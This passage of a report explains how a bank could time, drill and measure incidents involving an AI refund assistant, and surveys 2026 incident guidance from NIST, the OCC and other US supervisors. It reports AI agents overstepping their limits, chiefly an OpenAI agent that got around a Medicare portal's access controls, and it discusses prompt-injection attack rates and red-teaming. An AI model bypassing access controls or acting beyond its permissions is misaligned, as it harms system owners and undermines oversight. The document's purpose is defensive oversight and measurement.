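| Time to detect | Subtract the date the harm began from the date staff noticed it | Incidents that nobody noticed are missing |
| Time to contain | Time staff from detection until the system can do no further harm | Staff stop the clock after cutting off one tool of several |
| Time to notify | Compare when the bank or vendor knew with when the affected party knew | The sender counts an unread email as notice |
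| Time to recover | Time the return to normal service | "Normal" may mean running but not yet safe |
| Tolerable outage | Work out when a delay would seriously harm customers | Managers choose a figure that their systems already meet |
| Manual share | Have staff process real cases by hand, and count them | The bank picks its fastest staff and a quiet day |
| Safe degradation | Remove or replace the model in a copy of the system, and follow each open case | The copy holds only a few simple cases |
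| Drill results | Stage a failure and record what staff do | Staff know the date and the scenario |

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around the access controls of a statistics portal and opened non-public files. The portal is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregated data and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

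According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, OpenAI discovered the access during a wider review, which it began partly because AI agents being tested had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. All dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

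| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

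Many news reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, put the delay before OpenAI's email at 84 days, counting from 18 June to 10 September. That count uses the American date for the access and the Australian date for the email. In American time, OpenAI sent the email on 9 September, just under 83 days after the access. A one-day error matters little here, but it could matter a great deal to a bank with a vendor abroad and a reporting deadline of a few hours, so the bank and the vendor should record times in the same time zone.

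The total also combines two delays. OpenAI took about 54 days to find the access and another 29 to tell the agency. A strict deadline for reporting known incidents could have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had planned to finish investigating before giving the agencies any details, and has since conceded that it should have shared its early findings with them. Delaying publication of an unfixed weakness makes sense because other attackers could use it. That reason doesn't apply to privately warning the system's owner, who needs the information to fix it.

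Services Australia would get different figures from the same events. It learned of the access after about 84 days, and only because OpenAI told it. The weakness stayed open until at least 14 September, the date of the first repairs in the tabled documents, so other attackers had at least 87 days to find it.

The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. A check at a fixed time each day should find any message within 24 hours, but this one waited 35 and a half hours. Bot Mutiny notes that staff then took until 22 September to contact OpenAI for details. A sender who measures time to notify by the date of the email leaves out both delays.

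OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors tests in real time and had reported another improper access to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). That sounds like a great improvement on 83 days, but the comparison depends on whether the 48 hours ran from the access or from its discovery.

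### Timing an incident at the bank

OpenAI recorded a 54-day detection time because it searched what Information Age describes as billions of agent runs. Without that search, it would have had no such incident to report, and its average time to detect would have been lower. The average can therefore rise when an organisation starts searching properly, and rewarding managers for a low average gives them a reason not to search.

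The bank can get around this by staging incidents. Suppose it makes the refund assistant pay 20 wrongful refunds into accounts the bank controls, without warning the fraud desk. Staff find eight after one day and four after ten days, and never find the other eight. The average time to detect is four days, but that average leaves out the eight refunds staff missed. Reporting that staff found 40% within a day and 60% within 30 days is more informative, because those percentages are of all 20 refunds.

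Time to contain matters most when losses grow by the minute. In the eight-hour attack that costs the bank $1,350 a minute, the loss is $148,500 if staff need 90 minutes to notice the attack and 20 to switch off the refund tool. With a $10,000 daily ceiling, the assistant reaches the limit in about seven and a half minutes, so a faster response would save very little that day. But each further day that the attack goes unnoticed could cost another $10,000. With the ceiling in place, detecting a refund attack days sooner matters more than containing it minutes sooner, but minutes still matter for leaked account records, which have no such ceiling.

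Containment also has to cover every tool involved in the incident. If staff block payments in five minutes but leave the assistant's access to email and account records open for three hours, the time to contain is three hours.

The bank should test how quickly its own staff read incident notifications, as well as whether the vendor sends them as promised. It can ask the vendor to send a harmless test warning at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and record when somebody with authority reads it. The contract should also state when the notification period begins. The wording "within 24 hours of confirming an incident" sets no limit on how long the vendor can take to confirm it.

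Recovery has several possible end points. The assistant might be running again after two hours and pass a test with new malicious emails after three days, and the bank might repay the last affected customer after 12 days. Restoring the assistant from a backup gets it running in two hours but also brings back the weakness that the attacker used. A bank should report all three times and keep the refund tool off until the assistant passes the test.

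### Working without the assistant

The manual share and the tolerable outage are closely related. Suppose the bank promises refunds within *W* days, and staff can process a share *m* of normal demand by hand, taking the oldest requests first. After *t* days without the assistant, the oldest unpaid request is *t*(1 − *m*) days old. The promise breaks when that age reaches *W*, so the longest tolerable outage is

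*T* = *W* / (1 − *m*).

The bank receives 10,000 refund requests a week, and each takes five minutes by hand. Four trained employees working 40 hours each could process 1,920 of them, or 19%. If the bank promises refunds within ten days, it can tolerate an outage of about 12 days, only two more than with no manual staff. With 15 employees, the share rises to 72% and the tolerable outage to about 36 days. Both outage estimates assume that there was no backlog when the outage began and that the assistant clears the queue quickly when it returns.

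The result is sensitive to the assumed five minutes per request. If the bank timed its best staff on easy cases and real ones take eight minutes, the 15 employees can handle only 45% of requests, and the tolerable outage falls to about 18 days. The employees also have other jobs, and customers make more enquiries during an outage. The bank should therefore measure the share of requests they can handle by having the people who would do the work process a normal day's requests.

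A vendor can also withdraw or replace a model overnight. To see whether the assistant degrades safely, testers can remove the model from a copy of the system while 500 refund requests are open and track each one. If 480 reach the staff queue, 14 disappear and six are paid twice, 96% of the requests end safely. The bank should still investigate each of the other 20, because lost requests and double payments need different fixes.

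Switching automatically to a second vendor's model would keep the service running, and the uptime figure might stay at 100%. But the substitute may be much easier to attack, so the bank has to red-team it in advance and report the hours the service runs on it separately from normal uptime.

### What drills add

A self-assessed incident response plan is easy to count, but it is weak evidence of how well staff would respond. Australia's national auditor, the ANAO, reported that 82% of one group of government bodies had assessed themselves as having such a plan. The same audit found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing incidents were only "partly effective" and that the agency was poorly placed to ensure business continuity or disaster recovery, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. The audit predates the Medicare breach and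 doesn't explain it.

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an imaginary incident. They can discover that two people each think the other is authorized to switch off the refund tool. They cannot measure how long it takes to switch off, because nobody actually does it. To measure that, the bank needs a live drill in a copy of the system, or in the real one at a quiet hour.

Announcing a drill's date or having the author of the procedure in the room distorts the result. Repeating a scenario also distorts it, because times improve as staff memorise the answers. A drill that finds no faults may have been too easy. The most useful results are the faults found, the share that staff fixed before the next drill, and the times for a scenario they hadn't seen.

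### Why NIST is revising its incident guidance

NIST's main guide to incident response is SP 800-61. Its third revision, finalised in April 2025, organises the advice around the Cybersecurity Framework (NIST, 2025). The guide covers cybersecurity incidents, as Nelson (2026) told a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. A mistaken refund that no attacker caused might not qualify.

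The workshop brought together more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. NIST published its findings on 2 November as Internal Report (IR) 8621, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Participants thought that existing practice falls short for AI in several ways, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*:

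- **Detection.** Security tools watch networks, devices and logins. A hijacked refund assistant uses its normal login to make a payment it has permission to make, so these tools may show nothing unusual.
- **Containment.** Responders often isolate an infected computer. An agent may act through many connected services, so they also have to cancel its credentials and permissions.
- **Investigation.** A model may respond differently to the same email the next day, which makes the incident hard to reproduce.
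- **Evidence.** The vendor, the cloud host or a reseller may hold the records that the bank needs. Participants wanted contracts to include incident notification, audit rights and commitments to provide evidence.

Agents may also fail faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk. If a fraud reaches the daily ceiling in seven and a half minutes, even staff who always respond within 20 minutes may be too late to stop it. The bank needs automatic limits and should measure whether they trigger.

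In an abstract for the workshop (NIST, 2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services called the traditional cycle of preparation, detection, containment and recovery "proven", but warned that organisations deploy AI faster than they update their response plans. That suggests adapting the guide, as NIST plans to do.

NIST is considering dividing its new guidance into two parts. Part A would cover attacks on AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The division follows the workshop's opening presentation, in which Raunak and Cihon (2026, *AI Incident Management*) distinguish attacks on AI from incidents in which its use or failure causes harm. According to MeriTalk, NIST has set no deadlines for the guidance.

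A wrongful $195 payment by the refund assistant could fall under either part. It is an attack if a fraudster's email caused it and a malfunction if the assistant misread the refund policy. The payment looks the same to the fraud desk either way, and finding the cause may take days. Staff should therefore contain the incident first and classify it later, but report attacks and malfunctions separately, since a fraudster may be trying to avoid detection and a faulty assistant usually isn't.

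Two organisations can also classify the same event differently. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers who train and test agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so a refund issued by a hijacked agent would not count. The Medicare breach appears to be a control incident for OpenAI, but it was an ordinary cybersecurity incident for Services Australia. A database that combined both organisations' reports without matching them would count the breach twice.

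### Too few incidents to check the figures

A bank may report an average detection time of ten days based on only three incidents. If detection times follow an exponential distribution, a common simple assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about four to 48 days. With 30 incidents and the same average, it would narrow to about seven to 15 days. A bank with three incidents a year would need a decade to collect 30, and would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

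Pooling incidents across companies would help, but few public records exist. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes an analysis of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% involved no attacker. That leaves about eight attacks in 34 years. The analysis cannot show that attacks are rare, because it covered incidents reported in the media and missed those that companies kept quiet or that nobody found newsworthy.

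Newer counts disagree widely. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga writes that four leading AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, while his own tally is probably over 80. He also writes that a false police tip from an Anthropic model went undiscovered for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. His company sells security services and he chose striking examples, so the average of these delays would be a poor benchmark for a bank. The gap between the two counts still suggests that the total depends heavily on who counts and how.

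Even an agreed count of incidents would not give a rate, because companies rarely publish how many agents they run, for how long and with what permissions. Thirty incidents would be alarming among a thousand agents but might not be among a billion runs.

In Australia, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, although OpenAI and Anthropic have told the country's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare breach. One of them is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*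 (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty. Some news reports nevertheless described reporting as now mandatory. The government plans legislation for 2027.

In the United States, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September to create a five-member board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks. Such a board could explain a few serious failures in detail. To provide benchmarks, regulators would also need routine reports from many firms that use the same definitions and record the same four times: when the harm began, when someone noticed it, when the affected party learned of it, and when safe service resumed. The incident reports that European banks file under DORA could supply some of this data if supervisors published the times without naming the banks.

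Meanwhile, the bank can collect more data by recording near misses, such as a wrongful refund that the payment software blocked. Near misses should be much more common than losses, and they test the same detection and response. A target for reducing them would be a mistake, because the easiest way to meet it is to stop recording them.

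## April to November 2026: American bank supervisors

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC) excludes generative AI and agents. In November the OCC published a separate framework to help its examiners ask about those systems.

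### The guidance of April 2026

The main ideas of the 2011 guidance remain, including effective challenge and the comparison of predictions with outcomes. The agencies changed how widely these ideas apply and how strongly examiners can insist on them.

| | 2011 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce estimates | A "complex" method of this kind, excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules |
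| Banks concerned | No general size limit | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review | Every model at least once a year | As often as the model's purpose, method and changes warrant |
| Ignoring the guidance | No breach of law, but examiners used the text to decide what to ask | "Will not result in supervisory criticism" |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Examiners may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that come from poor management of model risk, according to a footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). An unsafe or unsound practice is, roughly, conduct that exposes a bank to an abnormal risk of loss. Supervisors can order a bank to stop such conduct even if no guidance covers it.

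The April guidance covers the bank's card-fraud model, which learns from data but doesn't generate content, and excludes the refund assistant. Coverage depends on the technology rather than its use, which has odd results. The guidance would apply if the bank scored loan applicants with a conventional statistical model, but not if it asked a language model for the same score.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, explains that generative and agentic models were excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and that each bank's own risk-management and governance practices should determine the controls for them. In practice, that leaves the assistant to the bank's existing work on suppliers, technology, privacy and consumer protection.

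The agencies were also trying to reduce the burden of supervision. In October 2025 the OCC announced that it would not criticise a community bank solely for how often or how widely it validated its models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025).

Critics accepted that the old guidance suited language models poorly but objected that nothing replaced it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes both points and adds a problem specific to agents. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner, a validator and performance thresholds. When several agents work on one process, each agent's output becomes the next one's input, so a mistake can pass through all of them before any owner sees it.

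A bank can still apply the 2011 methods to its assistant, but banks no longer share a common idea of how much testing an examiner will accept. One bank might have independent validators send thousands of malicious emails while its competitor tries ten, and neither could point to a text that settled which was enough. State attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach from the agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

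In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request collects the views of banks and others before supervisors decide whether to write rules. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by the start of December. The FDIC did publish a narrower request about its examinations of banks' information technology. Among other things, the FDIC asked how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of new technology from controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

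### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC went further on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), for examiners of national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. The law firm Mayer Brown calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, had a person review it, and expects to keep updating it.

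The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Two components appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | What an examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human controls (approval or monitoring by a person); cybersecurity; privacy; compliance; data governance; model risk management |
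| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and recover while critical work continues | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

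The first component affects all the others. The OCC suggests that a bank state a system's limits "in terms that can be tested", according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). A bank can test whether a refund assistant "never pays more than $200 and never changes a customer's address", but "handles refunds responsibly" is too vague to test. An examiner may also treat an action outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. If the assistant waived a late fee that staff would have waived too, the bank would still have to explain the failure.

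Under the human controls, a person is "in the loop" if she approves an action before it happens, and "on the loop" if she watches the system and can step in. Either role can be a formality. For example, if one employee has to approve 10,000 refunds in a 40-hour week and a proper check takes five minutes, she has only about 14 seconds for each. The OCC warns about such high-volume approvals, and a bank can measure the problem by planting wrongful refunds in her queue and counting how many she rejects.

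### Six components in detail

For cybersecurity, the OCC extends the usual controls on access, software development, monitoring and recovery over the whole life of an AI system. It identifies prompt injection, poisoned data or models, model extraction and leaks of sensitive information as threats, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Examiners may also count an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could try to use. If the bank gives the assistant a tool for changing postal addresses, the share of malicious emails that fool the model might stay at 1.2%, but each successful attack could do more harm. A bank should therefore report its attack success rate together with a list of what the assistant could do at the time.

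**Testing.** How much, how often and how independently a bank tests may depend on how much the use matters. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, writing in the National Law Review, lists adversarial tests, red-teaming, subjective evaluation and "LLM-as-a-judge" among the methods in the framework. In LLM-as-a-judge, a second language model grades the first one's output, which takes less human work but adds errors of its own. In the red team's test, 12 of 1,000 emails produced a refund. A judge that recognises 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the failed ones would report about 21 successes, only about half of them real. The payment log is a more reliable way to count refunds. A rude or misleading reply may leave no such record, so the bank should have people grade a sample and compare their grades with the model's.

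Validating a system once before launch may also not be enough if its answers vary and its vendor can change it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). In that case, the useful measure is the number of changes to the model, its instructions or its tools since the last test.

**Privacy.** For each use, a bank may work out which data the system needs, what the law and the customer's consent allow, how long the bank keeps the data, and whether any of it goes to the vendor or abroad. It may repeat this whenever the model, provider, data or purpose changes. The OCC also recognises that a system can infer facts that a customer never gave.

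The data governance component is more complicated because the system creates new data as it runs, including prompts, logs and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning so that software can search it). If a customer asks the bank to delete her letters, an employee might clear the archive but forget the embeddings made from them. Testers can measure what remains by deleting the letters of 20 invented customers and then searching the archive, the logs, the search index and the vendor's copies.

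**Third parties.** A bank remains accountable for an AI system that somebody else built or hosts. The OCC highlights what the provider can access, how it uses the bank's data, when it announces changes and incidents, who pays for errors, and how many of the bank's services depend on the same provider. Some dependence is hidden. For example, a supplier of call-centre software might add an assistant built on another company's model, under a contract the bank signed years earlier. The bank could ask every software supplier which model its product now uses and record the share that answer. It should treat a failure to answer as an unmeasured risk.

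**Operational resilience.** For autonomous or high-consequence uses, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system, keep working, recover and compensate customers. The OCC asks examiners to consider systems that stay up while doing the wrong thing, which uptime figures would not show. It also includes other people's AI agents that reach the bank through its ordinary channels. For example, a customer's shopping agent might misread a reply and repeat a refund request 50 times. The bank cannot repair or switch off that agent, but it can limit how often one account makes requests and measure how long staff need to block one agent without closing the channel to everyone else.

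**Performance monitoring.** Metrics and thresholds may depend on the system's consequences, autonomy and rate of change. The OCC also wants attention to rare events that could cause material harm, besides average performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). For example, the refund assistant pays about 520,000 refunds a year. A single night of fraud with 3,240 wrongful refunds, worth $648,000, would still leave 99.4% of the year's refunds correct, so a manager who saw only the annual accuracy figure might miss it.

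### Consequence before sophistication

The framework's basic principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. Risk classification may depend on those consequences, on how much authority the bank gives the agent and on how closely people supervise it, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the system. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

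The OCC illustrates the principle with four tiers and seven factors. The right-hand column applies the factors to the refund assistant.

| Factor | For the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Consequence of the decision | Money leaves the bank |
| Reversibility | The bank can often recover a refund but never a leaked record |
| Customer or financial impact | Up to $10,000 a day with the ceiling, $648,000 in a night without it |
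| Autonomy | Pays up to $200 without approval |
| Data sensitivity | Reads account records |
| Explainability | Staff can see what it did but cannot reliably establish why |
| Provenance | A vendor trained the model |

The OCC considers explainability, which indirectly takes some account of technical sophistication because complex models are harder to explain. It still gives complexity less weight than Singapore's supervisor did in its draft guidelines.

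The tiers run from Tier 1, the most critical, to Tier 4, which covers tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data, such as one that edits the wording of internal memos. The OCC prescribes no scoring formula and sets no fixed controls for any tier, so two examiners could reasonably place the same system in different tiers.

The assistant belongs in Tier 1, though the bank could dispute it. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the top tier as systems with significant autonomy whose customer or financial impact is "possible", while Greenberg Traurig describes the impact as high. The assistant plainly qualifies under Jones Day's description, but under Greenberg Traurig's the bank could argue that a $10,000 ceiling puts it in Tier 2. The assistant's access to account records weakens that argument, because the ceiling doesn't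 limit the harm from disclosing them. The bank would have a better case for a lower tier if its account software limited the assistant to one customer's file at a time and staff had to approve refunds, neither of which changes the model.

### What an examiner might ask

Examiners began asking about AI well before November. In June, people familiar with the examinations said that supervisors were asking banks about vendors, client data and kill switches, and one said that AI came up in every examination, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, examiners were also asking how banks limit agents, record their actions and shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both articles rely on anonymous sources because examinations are confidential.

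An examiner using the framework might ask the questions below. The measures are suggestions for this bank, and the OCC does not prescribe them.

| Component | Question about the refund assistant | Measure that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What must it never do, and who has checked? | Result of an attempt at each forbidden action, such as a $201 refund |
| Human controls | Can the reviewers really stop a payment? | Share of planted wrongful refunds they reject at normal speed |
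| Cybersecurity | Could a stranger's email move money? | 12 refunds from 1,000 emails, with the range, the number of wordings and the success rate of the best one |
| Testing | What has changed since the last test? | Number of changes to the model, instructions and tools |
| Privacy | Can one customer obtain another's data? | Unauthorised access rate, and the number of people affected |
| Third parties | How would you hear about a problem at the vendor? | Days of notice for changes, and hours until staff read a test warning |
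| Operational resilience | How do you stop it, and who pays refunds then? | Minutes to disable the refund tool in a live drill, and share of requests staff can process by hand |
| Performance monitoring | How would you notice a rare, expensive failure? | Share of staged wrongful refunds found within a day and within 30 days |

The framework would allow the bank to answer almost every question with a policy instead of a number. It also sets no pass mark, so an examiner who receives the figure of 1.2% has to judge it against what the assistant can do and the limit the bank set for itself.

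### How examination gives guidance its effect

The OCC says that the framework creates no new requirements, enforceable standards or supervisory expectations, and that the agency does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The framework is worded mostly in terms of what banks "may" or "could" do.

Law firms told their clients to use the framework to prepare anyway. Steptoe advises banks to be ready to show how they approve, test, monitor and control their most consequential systems. Polsinelli suggests starting with what each tool may do, which data it can reach and who can shut it down, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*. Mayer Brown suggests writing the limits into vendors' contracts, such as a clause forbidding a customer-service agent to issue refunds. These firms sell such advice, so they gain when banks take the framework seriously. Their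 reasoning is still sound, because it makes sense for a bank that knows the questions in advance to prepare answers.

Suppose an examiner asks what limits the assistant's refunds and learns that there is no daily ceiling and that nobody has tested the assistant with malicious emails. She cannot criticise the bank for departing from Bulletin 2026-54, but she can write that an untested system could lose $648,000 in a night and describe that as an unsafe practice. The framework helped her find the problem, and the legal basis for this criticism predates it. She would usually issue a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that the bank has to correct. If the bank does not correct it, the supervisor can start a formal enforcement action or lower the bank's rating, which may delay a merger.

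Many of the effects come earlier and don't require a finding. When examiners ask sixteen sets of questions, the easiest way to be ready is to keep sixteen files. Auditors then check the files, consultants sell templates for them, and vendors supply answers already filled in. The agencies themselves gave evidence of this in 2026, when they proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third-party risk, which was also nonbinding. They did so partly because banks had often read it as prescriptive and applied heavy oversight to every supplier, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*.

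American Banker's article on the April guidance goes further and argues that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory expectation whatever its label, because the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found it to be a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That finding does not establish that banks had to obey SR 11-7, because the Act defines "rule" broadly enough to include many non-binding documents that agencies must send to Congress.

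There is a good case that the framework will change little, because supervisors have made it harder for examiners to criticize banks. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* reports that in 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed a higher standard for issuing matters requiring attention, with priority for real financial risks over process and documentation, and that staff cuts have left fewer experienced examiners. The assistant's daily ceiling caps its losses at $3.65 million a year, about 0.01% of assets for a bank with $30 billion, and an examiner told to concentrate on material financial risk might reasonably leave it alone. In October 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the agencies to withdraw such limits on examiners because they could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To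 Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is more optimistic, arguing that examiners can use their existing tools without new rules. That is probably right for large losses. The framework was less than a month old at the end of November, and because examination reports are secret, outsiders may not learn for years how often anyone uses it.

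The higher bar for criticism makes measurement more valuable to the bank. If an examiner has to show that a weakness could cause material harm, the bank can use a tested ceiling and a recent attack test to show that its possible loss is small. Without such figures, it has to rely on the examiner's estimate.

### State supervisors and FINRA

Most American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and the state supervisors acted on AI at about the same time as the federal ones. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI.

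New York's Department of Financial Services had already advised firms on cybersecurity risks from AI in a letter of 16 October 2024. The letter described four risks. Two come from attackers who use AI, for instance to imitate a manager's voice. The other two are the large amounts of private data that AI systems hold and the firm's dependence on suppliers. The letter added no requirements, but it explained how firms should meet the department's binding cybersecurity regulation, known as Part 500, as AI changes the threats. For example, the department suggested watching for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract private information.

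Part 500 is law for the firms it covers. Subject to exemptions for small firms, they must have penetration tests at least once a year and report serious incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Every year they must also certify that they materially complied or acknowledge that they did not, and the chief executive and the head of information security must sign that statement. If the refund bank had a New York charter and its testers found that the assistant opened the wrong customer's file in 2% of attempts, both executives would have to consider that figure before signing. At a national bank, which answers to the OCC, the same figure might be recorded only in an examiner's notes. Part 500 does not set a maximum for the figure either.

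The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission, included a section on generative AI in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025. The risks FINRA lists for AI agents include acting without human validation, exceeding the authority the user intended, and taking steps that are hard to trace afterwards. It suggests that firms monitor what their agents can access, record what they do, and decide which actions need a person's approval.

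The FINRA report creates no new duties, but FINRA's Rule 3110 already requires each brokerage firm to maintain a system for supervising its business, whatever technology it uses. FINRA can fine a firm that does not. If the bank's brokerage arm let a similar assistant move customers' money and kept no record of its actions, a FINRA examiner could cite the rule without first showing that the practice was unsafe or unsound.
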